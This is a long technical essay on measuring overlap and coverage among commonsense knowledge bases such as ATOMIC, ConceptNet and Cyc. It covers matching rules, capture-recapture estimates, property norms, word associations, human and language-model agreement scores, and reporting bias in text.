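By these standards, "ATOMIC and ConceptNet barely overlap" is too vague to test. It would be more useful to say "About 0.3% of the triples in ConceptNet's 300,000-triple commonsense subset match a triple in ATOMIC, where a match requires a corresponding relation and the same head and tail after normalisation."

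## Finding out why entries go unmatched

Under Hwang and colleagues' matching rule, about 99.7% of ConceptNet's commonsense subset has no counterpart in ATOMIC. ATOMIC may lack that knowledge or hold some of it in another form. Correcting the match rate shows roughly how many counterparts a rule misses, but not why it misses them. To find out, someone has to read a sample of the unmatched entries and look for each one in the other resource by hand.

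### Sorting a sample by cause

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of unmatched entries from one resource.
2. Read each entry. If it is false, garbled or one worker's odd answer, record that as the cause and stop.
3. Search the other resource for the remaining entries under every relation, trying synonyms, broader and narrower terms, and the head and tail reversed.
4. If the search finds a counterpart, record why the rule missed it: different wording, a different relation or a different level of detail.
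5. If the search finds nothing, check what the builders set out to collect. The entry is either outside their subject matter or truly missing.

The search comes before the check on subject matter because resources often contain entries outside their main focus. ConceptNet, for example, is mostly about words and objects, but its volunteers also wrote that burying a cat involves digging a hole.

The table gives a real ConceptNet entry for each cause. Most come from the appendix to *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion* (Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018), which compares ConceptNet entries with 100,000 others. Most words in the entries are in their dictionary forms.

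| Cause | Unmatched entry | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | (egg, IsA, food) | (egg, IsA, type of food) |
| Different level of detail | (bridge, UsedFor, cross river) | (bridge, UsedFor, cross water) |
| Different relation | (bury cat, HasSubevent, dig hole) | (bury cat, HasFirstSubevent, dig hole) |
| Subject matter never aimed at | (coffee mug, AtLocation, cupboard) | Nothing in ATOMIC, where every head is an event |
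| Error or odd answer | (horse jump high when they, HasProperty, run) | No search needed |
| Truly missing | (clerk, CapableOf, stock shelve) | Only other tasks, such as (clerk, CapableOf, bag grocery) |

The entry about horses looks like a sentence that a program split in the wrong place. Odd answers can be harder to recognise, because an entry such as "wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat" is grammatical and even describes something a person could do.

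Some entries fit more than one cause, so readers need a fixed order of preference. One sensible order is wording, then relation, then level of detail, so that readers record a difference in meaning only when no closer counterpart exists. Under that order, the bridge entry would count as a different relation. Jastrzębski and colleagues classified it the same way, because their search also found (bridge, CapableOf, cross river).

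#### What a similar exercise found

Jastrzębski and colleagues examined ConceptNet alone to find out why programs scored so well at filling in its missing entries. They suspected that the test entries were too similar to the training entries. For each test entry, they retrieved the five nearest training entries by embedding distance, and people assigned the test entry to one of five categories.

They examined ConceptNet's highest-confidence entries, a random sample of its entries, and 300 highly ranked triples that a program had extracted from Wikipedia. The columns add up to less than 100% because they excluded false entries and those that weren't commonsense.

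| Closest training entry | High-confidence entries (%) | Random entries (%) | Wikipedia triples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, minor rewording | 65 | 21 | 14 |
| Different relation, minor rewording | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Same relation, related word | 4 | 16 | 17 |
| Different relation, related word | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| No directly related entry | 2 | 29 | 44 |

Test sets normally exclude exact copies of training entries, so a program that compared whole strings would presumably have found no matches here. Yet 87% of the high-confidence entries and 31% of the random ones were minor rewordings of training entries. Two parts of the same resource can therefore share a lot of knowledge even when none of their strings match.

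High-confidence entries are probably familiar facts that several volunteers contributed in different words, which could explain the contrast between 2% and 29% in the last row. If so, ConceptNet may cover the most familiar commonsense much better than a random sample of its entries suggests.

The 29% is probably too high as an estimate of missing knowledge, because the readers saw only five candidates. For (human, HasA, five finger on each hand), the candidates included five toes on each foot and two hands. Someone searching manually would also look under "hand". The team's distance measure was only a rough guide to novelty. Its correlation with people's judgements ranged from 0.22 to 0.47, and it worked less well for rare words and long phrases.

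#### A worked example

Suppose a reader sorts 200 unmatched entries, with these hypothetical results:

| Cause | Entries | Share | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different wording | 50 | 25% | Improve the matching rule |
| Different level of detail | 30 | 15% | Decide whether a general entry covers a specific one |
| Different relation | 20 | 10% | Revise the relation alignment |
| Subject matter never aimed at | 25 | 12.5% | Report separately |
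| Error or odd answer | 15 | 7.5% | Remove from the comparison |
| Truly missing | 60 | 30% | Count as missing knowledge |

The 95% margin of error for the last row is:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.064

The share of unmatched entries that are truly missing is therefore 30%, with an interval of about 24% to 36%. If 95% of the whole resource is unmatched, the truly missing entries make up 28.5% of it. Halving the margin would take a sample of about 800.

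The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the reader's mistakes. If a second reader found rewordings for 15 of the 60 missing entries, the share would fall to 22.5%, below the bottom of the interval. Such disagreements are likely. Even on the simpler task of rating how sensible some extracted triples were, two students in Jastrzębski and colleagues' study agreed with a kappa of only 0.48.

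### Entries that depend on context

Some entries are hard to sort because they hold only in a situation they don't mention. For example, the ATOMIC event "PersonX arrives the next day", which Mostafazadeh and colleagues criticise, has two such intents (a vacation and a reunion) and two such effects (relaxing and meeting friends). Only two of the four pairings of intent and effect make sense, and ATOMIC doesn't mark which, so a program can't use it to work out which effect is more likely for a given intent.

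The problem arises because Sap and colleagues collected intents and effects in separate tasks, from workers who could have had different situations in mind. In GLUCOSE, the same worker explains all ten dimensions of a sentence, so the answers describe one situation.

Missing context can lead a reader to record the wrong cause for an unmatched entry. Someone who sees only that PersonX arrives the next day and meets some friends might dismiss the entry as odd, although it makes sense for a reunion. Before recording an error, the reader should try to think of an ordinary situation in which the entry would be true. Two resources can also give different effects for the same event because their contributors imagined different situations, which leaves unmatched entries in both even though neither is wrong.

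Tying entries to stories solves only part of the problem. A general rule in GLUCOSE leaves out most of the story, keeping only the conditions that the worker wrote into it, for example that the thing someone makes is food. Mostafazadeh and colleagues also scored their trained models on each dimension separately, and didn't check whether the motive and the effect that a model generated for the same sentence were consistent.

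Cyc records context explicitly. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) describe about 10,000 named contexts, called microtheories. Each has assumptions, such as a year or a culture, that apply to all its statements. A query for Jedi returns several names in the Star Wars context, but in the real-world context the answer is that there are none. Anyone matching a Cyc statement with an ATOMIC triple would have to take the statement's context into account.

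### From low overlap to the breadth of commonsense

Hwang and colleagues write that the small overlap between resources highlights how hard it is to cover the scale and diversity of commonsense. The underlying reasoning resembles a method that biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If few fish in the second batch have marks, the lake must contain many fish. For two resources that independently sample the same body of knowledge, with |A| and |B| entries and S in common, the estimate is:

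estimated total = |A| × |B| / S

ATOMIC has 877,108 triples, ConceptNet's commonsense subset has 300,000, and the two share roughly 900, which gives a result of about 290 million. This is not a credible estimate, but it helps show how much the argument depends on its premises.

#### The matching is valid

If the matching rule finds only one in ten of the real counterparts, the resources actually share about 9,000 triples and the estimate drops to 29 million. Rules that compare strings can easily miss that many. *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Term Definitions* (2021) extracted candidate triples from Wiktionary and compared them with the English part of ConceptNet. For nearly every relation, more than 99% of the candidates had no match in ConceptNet. But the comparison treated concepts as strings, and the paper notes that synonyms may have affected the result.

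In *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, Ilievski and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison by label understates the overlap between resources. They think the overlap would probably stay low even if a program compared meanings, because the resources generally have complementary goals.

#### The resources sampled the same territory

The tiny overlap between ATOMIC and ConceptNet is poor evidence for the breadth of commonsense, because the two resources have complementary goals. Hwang and colleagues call the overlap unsurprising, since ATOMIC is about social behaviour and ConceptNet leans towards physical knowledge. Similarly, two batches of fish from different lakes would have no marked fish in common, however few fish each lake held.

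GLUCOSE and ATOMIC are a better test because both describe events, their causes and their effects. But GLUCOSE's workers responded to children's stories and ATOMIC's to a list of common phrases, so many events appear in only one of the two.

A failure of this premise doesn't show that commonsense is narrow, because people asked about the same event tend to think of the same obvious answers first. This raises the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. Biologists estimating fish populations have the same difficulty when some fish are easier to catch than others. Different subject matter has the opposite effect, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

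#### The entries are correct and widely shared

Errors would inflate the estimate, because two groups of people rarely make the same mistake. This effect is small for ATOMIC and the ConceptNet subset, where crowdworkers rejected at most a tenth of the triples, but much larger for TransOMCS.

An entry can also be correct without being common knowledge. A worker may read an unusual use for a popcorn bucket and accept it without having known it before. Accuracy ratings therefore don't measure how widely known the entries are. Finding that out requires asking people what they know.

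#### Each unmatched entry is a separate thing to learn

Even if the first three premises held, the estimate would count entries, and one piece of knowledge can produce a huge number of them. For example, GLUCOSE contains the general rule that giving something to someone results in that person possessing it. From this rule, a program can infer that a neighbour who receives a ladder has a ladder, and so on for any gift and recipient.

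Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of gift and 50 kinds of recipient, which makes 50,000 possible entries. If two resources each contain 500 of these, chosen at random, we would expect them to share only five, or 1%. The formula would correctly estimate 50,000 entries, but a person or program would need to learn only the one rule that covers them.

Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc would need on the order of a hundred million statements to record that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Its developers instead connected it to the biological classification of species and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

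This objection weakens the argument considerably, but it has limits. Rules have exceptions, and each exception must also be learned. For example, someone who is given a lift or a cold doesn't come to possess it in the usual sense. Other facts don't follow from any general rule. ATOMIC records that a person who calls the police needs to dial 911, and a rule could supply the need to dial a number but not which number to dial.

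To account for this when sorting, the reader can also check whether each truly missing entry follows from a general rule and what the other resource already contains. If 25 of the 60 missing entries in the hypothetical sample followed in this way, only 35 of the 200, or 17.5%, would be separate things to learn.

### Whether hand-built resources can cover enough

Hwang and colleagues' view that hand-built resources will never have enough coverage can be defended without the argument from overlap. Software that deals with ordinary language constantly encounters events that nobody listed in advance. Looking up an event fails if the resource doesn't include it, however many others it includes. A knowledge model such as COMET, by contrast, accepts any phrase as a head and generates a tail for it. Its training entries need to be accurate and cover many relations, but they don't need to be complete.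 However, nobody has checked the answers the model generates.

Mostafazadeh and colleagues also expect no fixed resource to be sufficient, and they point out that the right explanation depends on context. Even a complete list of reasons for arriving the next day wouldn't show which one applied in a particular story, whereas a model can read the story and produce an explanation that fits it. They don't expect a model to learn this from text alone, because text often leaves out basic rules, such as that someone has to be in a place to put something there. They propose taking a model that has already learned about words and concepts from text and training it on quality-checked explanations written by people. Both teams' proposals work only if the trained models can handle events they haven't seen before.

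Ilievski and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same low overlap. If resources contain mostly different knowledge, merging them adds a great deal, but nobody can tell what is still missing until someone matches the different names for the same thing, which the researchers call node resolution. Node resolution would also allow simple inferences. ConceptNet records that barbecues take place outdoors. If its nodes were linked to a hierarchy of concepts in which a park is an outdoor place, a program could infer that a barbecue might take place in a park.

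Some evidence suggests that merging helps. In *Consolidating Commonsense Knowledge*, Ilievski and colleagues counted the triples that connect words in a question with words in its possible answers. Across the training questions of four test collections, their merged graph had 1.9 to 3.8 times as many of these triples as ConceptNet alone. Part of the increase came from tidying up ConceptNet rather than adding other resources, and more triples don't necessarily lead to better answers.

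One question is where a lizard that lives in a warm place with lots of water probably lives, and the answer is a tropical rainforest. The merged graph linked water with "tropical", but even with seven sources it lacked the fact that tropical rainforests are warm.

Node resolution is also difficult to automate. When the team used a program to link WordNet's concepts to Wikidata's, students who checked the 112,012 proposed links accepted only 51%. ATOMIC's phrases are probably harder to link, because most of them don't have the written definitions that those concepts have.

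The developers of Cyc would question whether entries are the right thing to count. They looked through random pieces of text for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that the head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. Before adding such a fact, the developers made it as general as they could. For example, "Different horses don't share a leg" became a rule that different physical objects don't share physical parts.

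Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc can draw tens of billions of new conclusions from its tens of millions of handwritten statements in a single step of reasoning, and trillions of trillions in a few more. If so, a resource can have enormous coverage while sharing almost no entries with ATOMIC. Only 0.42% of ATOMIC's events appear in OpenCyc, but this figure measures stored events and leaves out what Cyc can work out, so it is not a fair test of Cyc.

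Deduction has practical limits, however, because a conclusion that follows in principle is of little use if the program can't reach it in time. *Controlling Search in Very large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (2016) attributes the difficulty of reasoning in Cyc to the size of the resource and the expressiveness of its language. Most of Cyc's inference procedures are specialised, each fast at one type of problem. The general-purpose one failed to finish in time on over a million consecutive queries, and the developers eventually switched it off.

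Lenat and Marcus also concede that, after about 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc's knowledge is often not deep or broad enough. They propose combining Cyc with language models, partly by having it generate millions or billions of statements for training them. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) argues that research in this tradition has concentrated on the knowledge that common sense requires, neglected other elements, and produced no robust system with general common sense.

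A better way to test Cyc's coverage would be to turn a random sample of ATOMIC's triples into questions and count how many Cyc answers correctly within a time limit. Outside researchers can't run that test on the full system unless Cycorp gives them access.

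## Measuring coverage against what people say

Overlap between two resources doesn't show how complete either one is. Two small resources could share all 1,000 of their entries and still lack nearly everything people know, while two large ones could each cover their own subject well and share nothing. Measuring completeness would require a list of everything people know, which doesn't exist. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody can list everything elephants can do. Researchers therefore collect statements that people make when asked, and count how many of them a resource contains.

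### Property norms

Psychologists who study concepts ask people to list the properties of everyday things, for example that a banana is yellow and soft. The pooled answers are called property norms. One set, from the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB), covers 638 concepts. Nguyen and colleagues used its 22,600 short sentences to test ASCENT++ and five other resources. For each sentence, a program used embeddings to find the most similar assertion in the resource, and counted the sentence as covered if the cosine similarity reached a threshold. They call the result *relative recall* because it measures coverage of this list only.

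The table gives the percentage of CSLB sentences that each resource covers. The last column counts only the 100 highest-ranked assertions per concept. TupleKB is a collection of science facts extracted from web pages.

| Resource | Assertions (millions) | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 0.98 | Threshold 0.96 | 0.96, top 100 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasimodo | 6.3 | 10.88 | 19.36 | 21.87 | 11.05 |
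| TransOMCS | 18.5 | 9.06 | 16.47 | 19.70 | 4.04 |
| ASCENT++ | 2.0 | 7.95 | 14.64 | 17.54 | 12.70 |
| ASCENT | 8.6 | 5.82 | 12.62 | 17.09 | 9.60 |
| ConceptNet | 0.5 | 1.13 | 3.53 | 5.47 | 5.29 |
| TupleKB | 0.3 | 0.58 | 2.49 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

Even the best result leaves 78% of the sentences unmatched. CSLB has about 35 sentences per concept, so 100 assertions would be enough to cover them all, but no resource's top 100 covered more than 12.7%.

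Lowering the threshold from 1.00 to 0.96 raises ConceptNet's score almost fivefold, from about 255 sentences to about 1,240, but only doubles Quasimodo's, so Quasimodo's lead shrinks from nearly tenfold to fourfold. The threshold can also change the ranking. With only the top 100 assertions, TransOMCS is ahead of ConceptNet at 1.00 (1.85% against 1.10%) but slightly behind it at 0.98 (3.24% against 3.39%).

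A threshold of 0.96 is also strict by the team's own standard. When they grouped paraphrases to build ASCENT++, they allowed statements to merge up to a distance of 0.5, which corresponds to a cosine of 1 − 0.5²/2, or 0.875. If they used the same embedding model in both steps, the evaluation counted many pairs as misses that the team would have treated as paraphrases when building ASCENT++. A threshold of 0.875 would probably give much higher recall, but also more false matches. Finding the most accurate threshold would require a sample of matches and misses that people have checked.

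ConceptNet's statements are of high quality, but it scores low because it records so few about each concept. Crowdworkers judged 96.0% of its statements to be true at least sometimes, the highest rate of any resource in the evaluation. They also judged saliency by deciding whether they would mention a statement if they had two minutes to explain the concept to a child. ConceptNet again came first, with 79.2% of its top ten statements per concept judged salient, compared with 68.8% for ASCENT++ and 40.4% for TransOMCS. Removing the limit of 100 assertions hardly raises ConceptNet's recall, presumably because few concepts have that many. TransOMCS gains far more because it contains much of what people say but ranks it below the first 100 assertions.

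Quasimodo may do well because it was built from questions people ask. In *Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums*, Romero, Razniewski and colleagues (2019) collected questions such as "why do cats purr", which take for granted that cats purr. People who ask such questions and people who list properties are probably drawn to the same noticeable features.

Some of the loss in ASCENT++ came from a deliberate final cleaning step. Before that step, it had 7.5 million assertions and covered 22.1% of the sentences at 0.96. Cleaning raised the share of typical statements from 82.2% to 88.4% but lowered recall by 4.6 points, so the discarded material included things that people say.

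#### Limits of the reference list

CSLB describes things, so the test doesn't cover causes, motives or feelings. Nguyen and colleagues left out ATOMIC for this reason. They also couldn't measure COMET's recall, because a model can keep generating statements indefinitely.

The length of a reference list also depends on how its compilers collected it. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* compares CSLB with an older set of norms on the 415 concepts they share, counting only properties mentioned at least five times. CSLB has an average of 2.15 more properties per concept. Testing a knowledge base against CSLB would therefore include properties that testing it against the older norms would leave out.

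Relative recall gives every sentence equal weight, whether most participants mentioned the property or only a few. A newer dataset would allow properties to be weighted by how many people mentioned them. For *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* (2026), 100 people each gave three features for every object, 78,000 answers in total. If 90 people mentioned an elephant's trunk and five mentioned its wrinkled knees, a resource with only the trunk would cover half of the properties but about 95% of the mentions. The second figure better measures whether the resource has what most people would think of.

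### Word associations

In a word-association study, people see a cue such as "camping" and write the first words that come to mind, such as "hike", "nature" or "trail". The largest English collection, the Small World of Words, has some 12,000 cues and more than 90,000 participants, who gave up to three responses to each cue they saw. In *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet*, Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2021) turned these answers into a graph that links each cue to its responses, and compared the graph with the English part of ConceptNet 5.6.

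| | ConceptNet | Small World of Words |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,080,759 | 124,626 |
| Links | 3,009,636 | 1,593,564 |
| Nodes also in the other graph | 7% | 58% |
| Links also in the other graph | 6% | 15% |

Two nodes matched if their strings were identical. Associations have no relation labels, so a link matched whenever both graphs connected the same two nodes, regardless of direction or relation type. Even with this loosest possible matching of relations, ConceptNet lacks 85% of the links.

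The two percentages for links have different explanations. The graphs share about 71,000 nodes, and ConceptNet has 691,000 links between them. About 190,000 of ConceptNet's links also appear as associations, which is 6% of all its links but roughly 27% of those between shared nodes. Much of ConceptNet's mismatch therefore comes from words that people rarely think of. About 74% of its links come from Wiktionary, and 24% of its nodes don't appear in Google's counts of word sequences in books, compared with 1.5% for the associations. In the other direction, vocabulary explains very little, because 95% of the association links join two words that ConceptNet contains, and the mismatch comes mostly from links it lacks between those words.

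Some of those missing connections matter little, because people can associate two words without asserting anything about them. Someone who answers "family" to "camping" may be remembering one holiday. The graph has about 130 different responses per cue, so many probably come from only one or two people. Counting only the responses that several people gave would be a fairer test of ConceptNet.

The overlap also varies by relation. ConceptNet has few links between contrasting concepts, but a relatively high share of them also appear as associations. Negated links make up 0.7% of the associations and 0.3% of ConceptNet, and only 4% of them overlap.

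#### Everyday situations

Liu and colleagues also tested how directly each graph represents the knowledge behind ordinary activities. They used 3,487 short narratives about 200 situations, such as growing vegetables, whose writers were told to explain everything as if to a child. A program picked out each verb and the people or things involved, and looked for the shortest path between them in each graph. For example, "water" and "garden" are linked directly in the association graph, but ConceptNet connects them through "earth". Paths were shorter on average in the association graph, and the team concluded that it encodes such knowledge more directly.

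The association graph's density weakens that conclusion. It is more than 30 times as dense as ConceptNet, so even two unrelated words would tend to be closer together in it. Comparing the paths with those between randomly chosen words would have shown how much of the difference comes from density alone. Some short paths are also accidental. For example, the associations connect "cover" with "hole" through "band", presumably because of cover bands. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people would need to check the paths.

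#### Question answering

Finally, the team gave each graph to a system that answers multiple-choice questions with the help of the language model ALBERT. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the version of the system that uses paths between concepts.

| Test | ALBERT alone | With ConceptNet | With associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.8 | 75.6 | 74.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 63.5 | 64.7 | 66.4 |
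| MCScript2.0 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |

ConceptNet had an advantage on CommonsenseQA, whose questions crowdworkers wrote from parts of ConceptNet. The differences between the two graphs were not statistically significant, so two resources that share few links can be about equally useful for a task. But the gains were at most three points over a language model that is now several generations old, so the tests may have depended little on what either graph contains. Relation labels didn't help, since merging ConceptNet's relations into seven broad types or a single one raised accuracy.

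### Estimating the total

Measuring coverage against a reference list does not show how much the list itself is missing. Capture-recapture, a method also used to count fish, estimates the total number of items from two incomplete lists. If the second list is a fair sample of all the items, the fraction of it that also appears in the first list estimates how complete the first list is.

Epidemiologists use the method on patient records. *Alzheimer's disease*, a study of the French department of Alpes-Maritimes, found 3,824 patients in health insurance data and 2,594 in a national database, with 856 in both. The estimated total is 3,824 × 2,594 / 856, or 11,588 patients, so the insurance data covered 33% of cases and the database 22%.

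The same reasoning doesn't carry over to ATOMIC and ConceptNet's commonsense subset. The two lists of patients came from the same population, and two records either belonged to the same person or didn't. The two resources weren't drawn from the same population, and their entries can match only in part. If the reasoning did apply, the estimate of about 290 million entries would mean that ATOMIC holds 0.3% of all commonsense and ConceptNet 0.1%.

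A made-up example shows how far the estimate can go wrong. Suppose common sense consists of 2,000 facts, half about objects and half about social life, and two resources each hold 500 of them. In the first row below, both resources draw evenly on the two halves. In the remaining rows, one resource holds 450 social facts and 50 object facts, while the second holds 50 social facts and 450 object facts.

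| Situation | Shared facts found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Same territory, every match found | 125 | 2,000 |
| Different territory, every match found | 45 | 5,556 |
| Different territory, one match in five found | 9 | 27,778 |

Differences in subject matter nearly triple the estimate, and missed paraphrases multiply it by a further five. Auditing the matching rule can correct for the missed paraphrases. The error from subject matter is harder to correct because that requires knowing how much knowledge each kind of subject contains, which is what the method was supposed to measure.

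#### Borrowing from ecology

The assumptions hold better when many people answer the same question about the same concept. Ecologists who survey a forest several times know that they have missed some species, and estimate how many from the species they saw only once or twice. Lagos, Chaigneau and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Just Count*, adapted one of these estimators, Chao2, to property lists. Each participant counts as one survey and each property as a species. A general form of the estimator, which *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg* gives for repeated surveys, is:

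unseen = (M − 1)/M × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

M is the number of participants, f₁ the number of properties that exactly one of them listed, and f₂ the number that exactly two listed. If many properties came up only once, many more probably didn't come up at all.

Suppose 30 people list 60 properties of bananas, with 28 mentioned once and 14 mentioned twice. The estimated number of unseen properties is 29/30 × 28² / (2 × 14), or about 27, for a total of 87. If a resource contained 30 of the 60 listed properties, its relative recall would be 50%. If it contained none of the unseen ones, it would cover 34% of the estimated total. Relative recall can therefore overstate coverage even when the matching is perfect.

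In simulations based on property lists in three languages, Lagos and colleagues found that Chao2, especially its bias-corrected version, was more accurate than counting the properties on the lists. Canessa, Chaigneau and colleagues (2020), in *How to carry out conceptual properties norming studies as parameter estimation studies*, argue against the usual practice of asking the same number of people about every concept. A concept with many rarely mentioned properties presumably needs more participants for its list to be as complete as the others.

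Different wordings of the same property can still be counted separately. If six of the 28 properties with one mention were rewordings of more common ones, the number of observed properties would fall to 54 and the estimated total to about 71. One person can at least check 60 short phrases about bananas for rewordings by hand, which nobody could do for ATOMIC and ConceptNet.

The result is best read as a minimum. *Saved in translation?* (2026), which applies a related estimator to lost medieval literature, argues that a reliable lower bound is worth more than an inaccurate point estimate. But the lower bound can also be unreliable. In the simulations of *Estimating the size of hidden populations from register data*, Chao's estimator could be substantially biased when its assumptions failed, even when the sample included a large share of the population.

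ATOMIC's original answers might suit this method, because up to three workers answered each question about an event. After merging paraphrases, a researcher could count how many answers came from only one worker and how many came from two. Three workers are too few for a precise estimate for any single event, but averages over thousands of events could show whether the workers had nearly run out of things to say.

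### How widely people share the entries

Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, measured how many people agree with a statement, whereas coverage and estimated totals treat whatever somebody says as commonsense. Their 2,046 participants, nearly all in the United States, each rated 50 statements from a collection of 4,407. The collection includes 581 statements from ConceptNet and 697 from ATOMIC, along with aphorisms and statements from political emails, news and other participants. For each statement, people said whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would.

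Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, set out the calculation. If d is the share of raters who agree with a statement, the scores are:

consensus = 2 × |d − 0.5|

awareness = the share of raters who predict the majority's view correctly

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Consensus is 0 when opinion is evenly split and 1 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. Of 22 people, 19 agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 expected others to agree. The statement scores 0.73 for consensus, 0.95 for awareness and 0.83 for commonsensicality.

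The median statement scored 0.70. With an awareness of 0.95, that score corresponds to people splitting about 76% to 24% on whether they accepted the statement, not to 70% accepting it. Roughly half the statements therefore had at least that much disagreement. Facts scored an average of 9.4 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale, and statements about the physical world scored higher than those about social life. If that pattern holds within the knowledge bases, ConceptNet's statements about objects are more widely shared than ATOMIC's statements about people.

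Part of ATOMIC's disadvantage probably comes from how its entries read when turned into sentences. One became "If max attracts sam's attention then sam feels curious about max". In ATOMIC, curiosity is one of several reactions that workers thought possible, but the sentence reads like a rule, so a rater could reject it even while finding the reaction ordinary. Other sentences were ungrammatical, with "intends to to" in the middle, while ConceptNet's "A ball is round" has neither problem.

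Agreement on single statements is also a poor measure of how much a whole group has in common. If 90% of people accepted each of 50 statements, and their opinions on different statements were independent, only 0.5% would accept all 50. Whiting and Watts measured agreement across sets of claims as well, and found that large groups rarely agree on large sets.

People tend not to notice such differences. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023) reports that participants expected about two thirds of others to share their answers at most levels of actual agreement, even where almost nobody did. The crowdworkers who wrote ATOMIC and the volunteers behind ConceptNet may well have similarly overestimated how many people would say what they wrote.

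These ratings could help researchers interpret unmatched entries. The 1,278 statements from ConceptNet and ATOMIC already have scores, so a researcher could look for each one in the other resource and compare the scores of matched and unmatched statements. If the unmatched statements were less widely shared, the low overlap would mostly concern borderline common sense. If the scores did not differ, the resources would be missing things that nearly everyone accepts.

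#### The same questions for language models

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting put both questions to 35 language models and scored each model as if it were a human participant. The score combines how often the model agrees with the human majority and how often it predicts that majority correctly. Mixtral-8x22B scored highest, at 82.3%, which was above the scores of 64.5% of the people. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the human median. GPT-5, the newest model, released in August 2025, scored 75.7%.

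A model can score low here without lacking commonsense knowledge. Claude 3 Opus lost credit for disagreeing that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which 12 of 21 people accepted. That statement counts as much as one everyone agrees on. Most models did better when the test included only facts, and Mixtral-8x22B reached 86.2%.

The team also tested whether models can tell which statements people agree on. They treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that agrees, and used it to calculate each statement's commonsensicality. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, and GPT-4o's at only 0.13. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which cannot represent statements that divide people.

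For comparison, the scores from two random halves of the participants had a correlation of 0.60. That figure understates what a perfect model could achieve, because each half had only about 12 ratings per statement. The standard correction for halving a sample gives a reliability of 2 × 0.60 / 1.60, or 0.75, for the full set of ratings. A model that predicted the true level of agreement exactly would have a correlation of about √0.75, or 0.87, with the human scores. The combined scores of all 35 models accounted for 36% of the variation in human scores, about half of the 75% that a perfect model could account for.

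## Checking how much hand-collected knowledge is stated in text

People may all agree with a statement that hardly anyone writes down. Language models learn mainly from text, so they could learn what ATOMIC and ConceptNet contain if writers often state it. Otherwise, the hand-built resources may hold knowledge that text doesn't supply.

Text can also imply a commonsense fact without stating it. "Glasses often break when people drop them" states the fact, while "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" only implies it. The word "but" makes sense there because the speaker expected the glass to break. A collection of text omits the fact if none of its sentences states or implies it.

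### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, define reporting bias as a mismatch between how common something is in the world and how often people write about it. They demonstrate it with Google's counts of word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Expression | Occurrences | Compared with | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
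| breathed | 725,034 | murdered | 2,843,529 |
| exhaled | 168,985 | inhaled | 984,613 |
| was on time | 23,997 | was late | 368,922 |
| lost the race | 10,430 | won the race | 66,011 |
| his, her, my or your spleen | 47,216 | his, her, my or your eye(s) | 18,455,030 |

The web text similarly distorts how common different crashes are. In 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and 4.3 million car crashes, yet car crashes appear in the text only about three times as often as plane crashes.

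These counts mislead any program that treats frequency as a sign of truth. Knext, a program that extracts general statements from text, produced 934,721 statements that a person may have eyes but only 1,568 that a person may have a spleen. Extraction can also distort the counts. Murder appears more often than breathing in the web text, but Knext recorded breathing more often, partly because it discards statements about murder that don't mention a victim.

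Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to writers' preference for what readers will find interesting, as well as to Grice's maxim. People mention a blue pencil but seldom a yellow one, and reporters covering a forest fire count the homes destroyed but not the chipmunks killed. People hardly ever state some facts, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, because they learn them before they can speak.

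Hand-built resources can have a similar bias. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its knowledge base included only famous people from that time.

### Whether more data overcomes the bias

If all writers leave out the same things, those things make up just as small a share of a larger collection. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested whether scale helps models that learn from captioned images. Caption writers seldom mention where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before or after. In LAION, which has two billion captioned images, an estimated 0.1% of captions express a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a relation in time and 1.7% a count.

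The team evaluated 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The versions were trained on between 80 million and two billion image-caption pairs. Larger models and more data did not improve performance on spatial relations or time. Performance on negation improved very slightly, but the error rate stayed around 87%. Counting improved more, but reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding translated captions from other languages lowered three of the four scores.

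People included negations and relations in time far more often when asked for them directly. When people described 100 photographs under the instructions of an older captioning project, two captions contained a negation and two a relation in time. Under instructions that asked for both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Workers on ATOMIC were also asked directly what PersonX needed to do before an event.

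These results leave the question open for language models. A caption appears next to a picture, so its writer can leave out more than a novelist can. The best commercial models in the study, from 2024, also did much better than OpenCLIP. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial relations and 97.0% on time, but only 64.7% on negation. Its training data are not public, so the improvement could come from scale, data collected for the purpose, or both.

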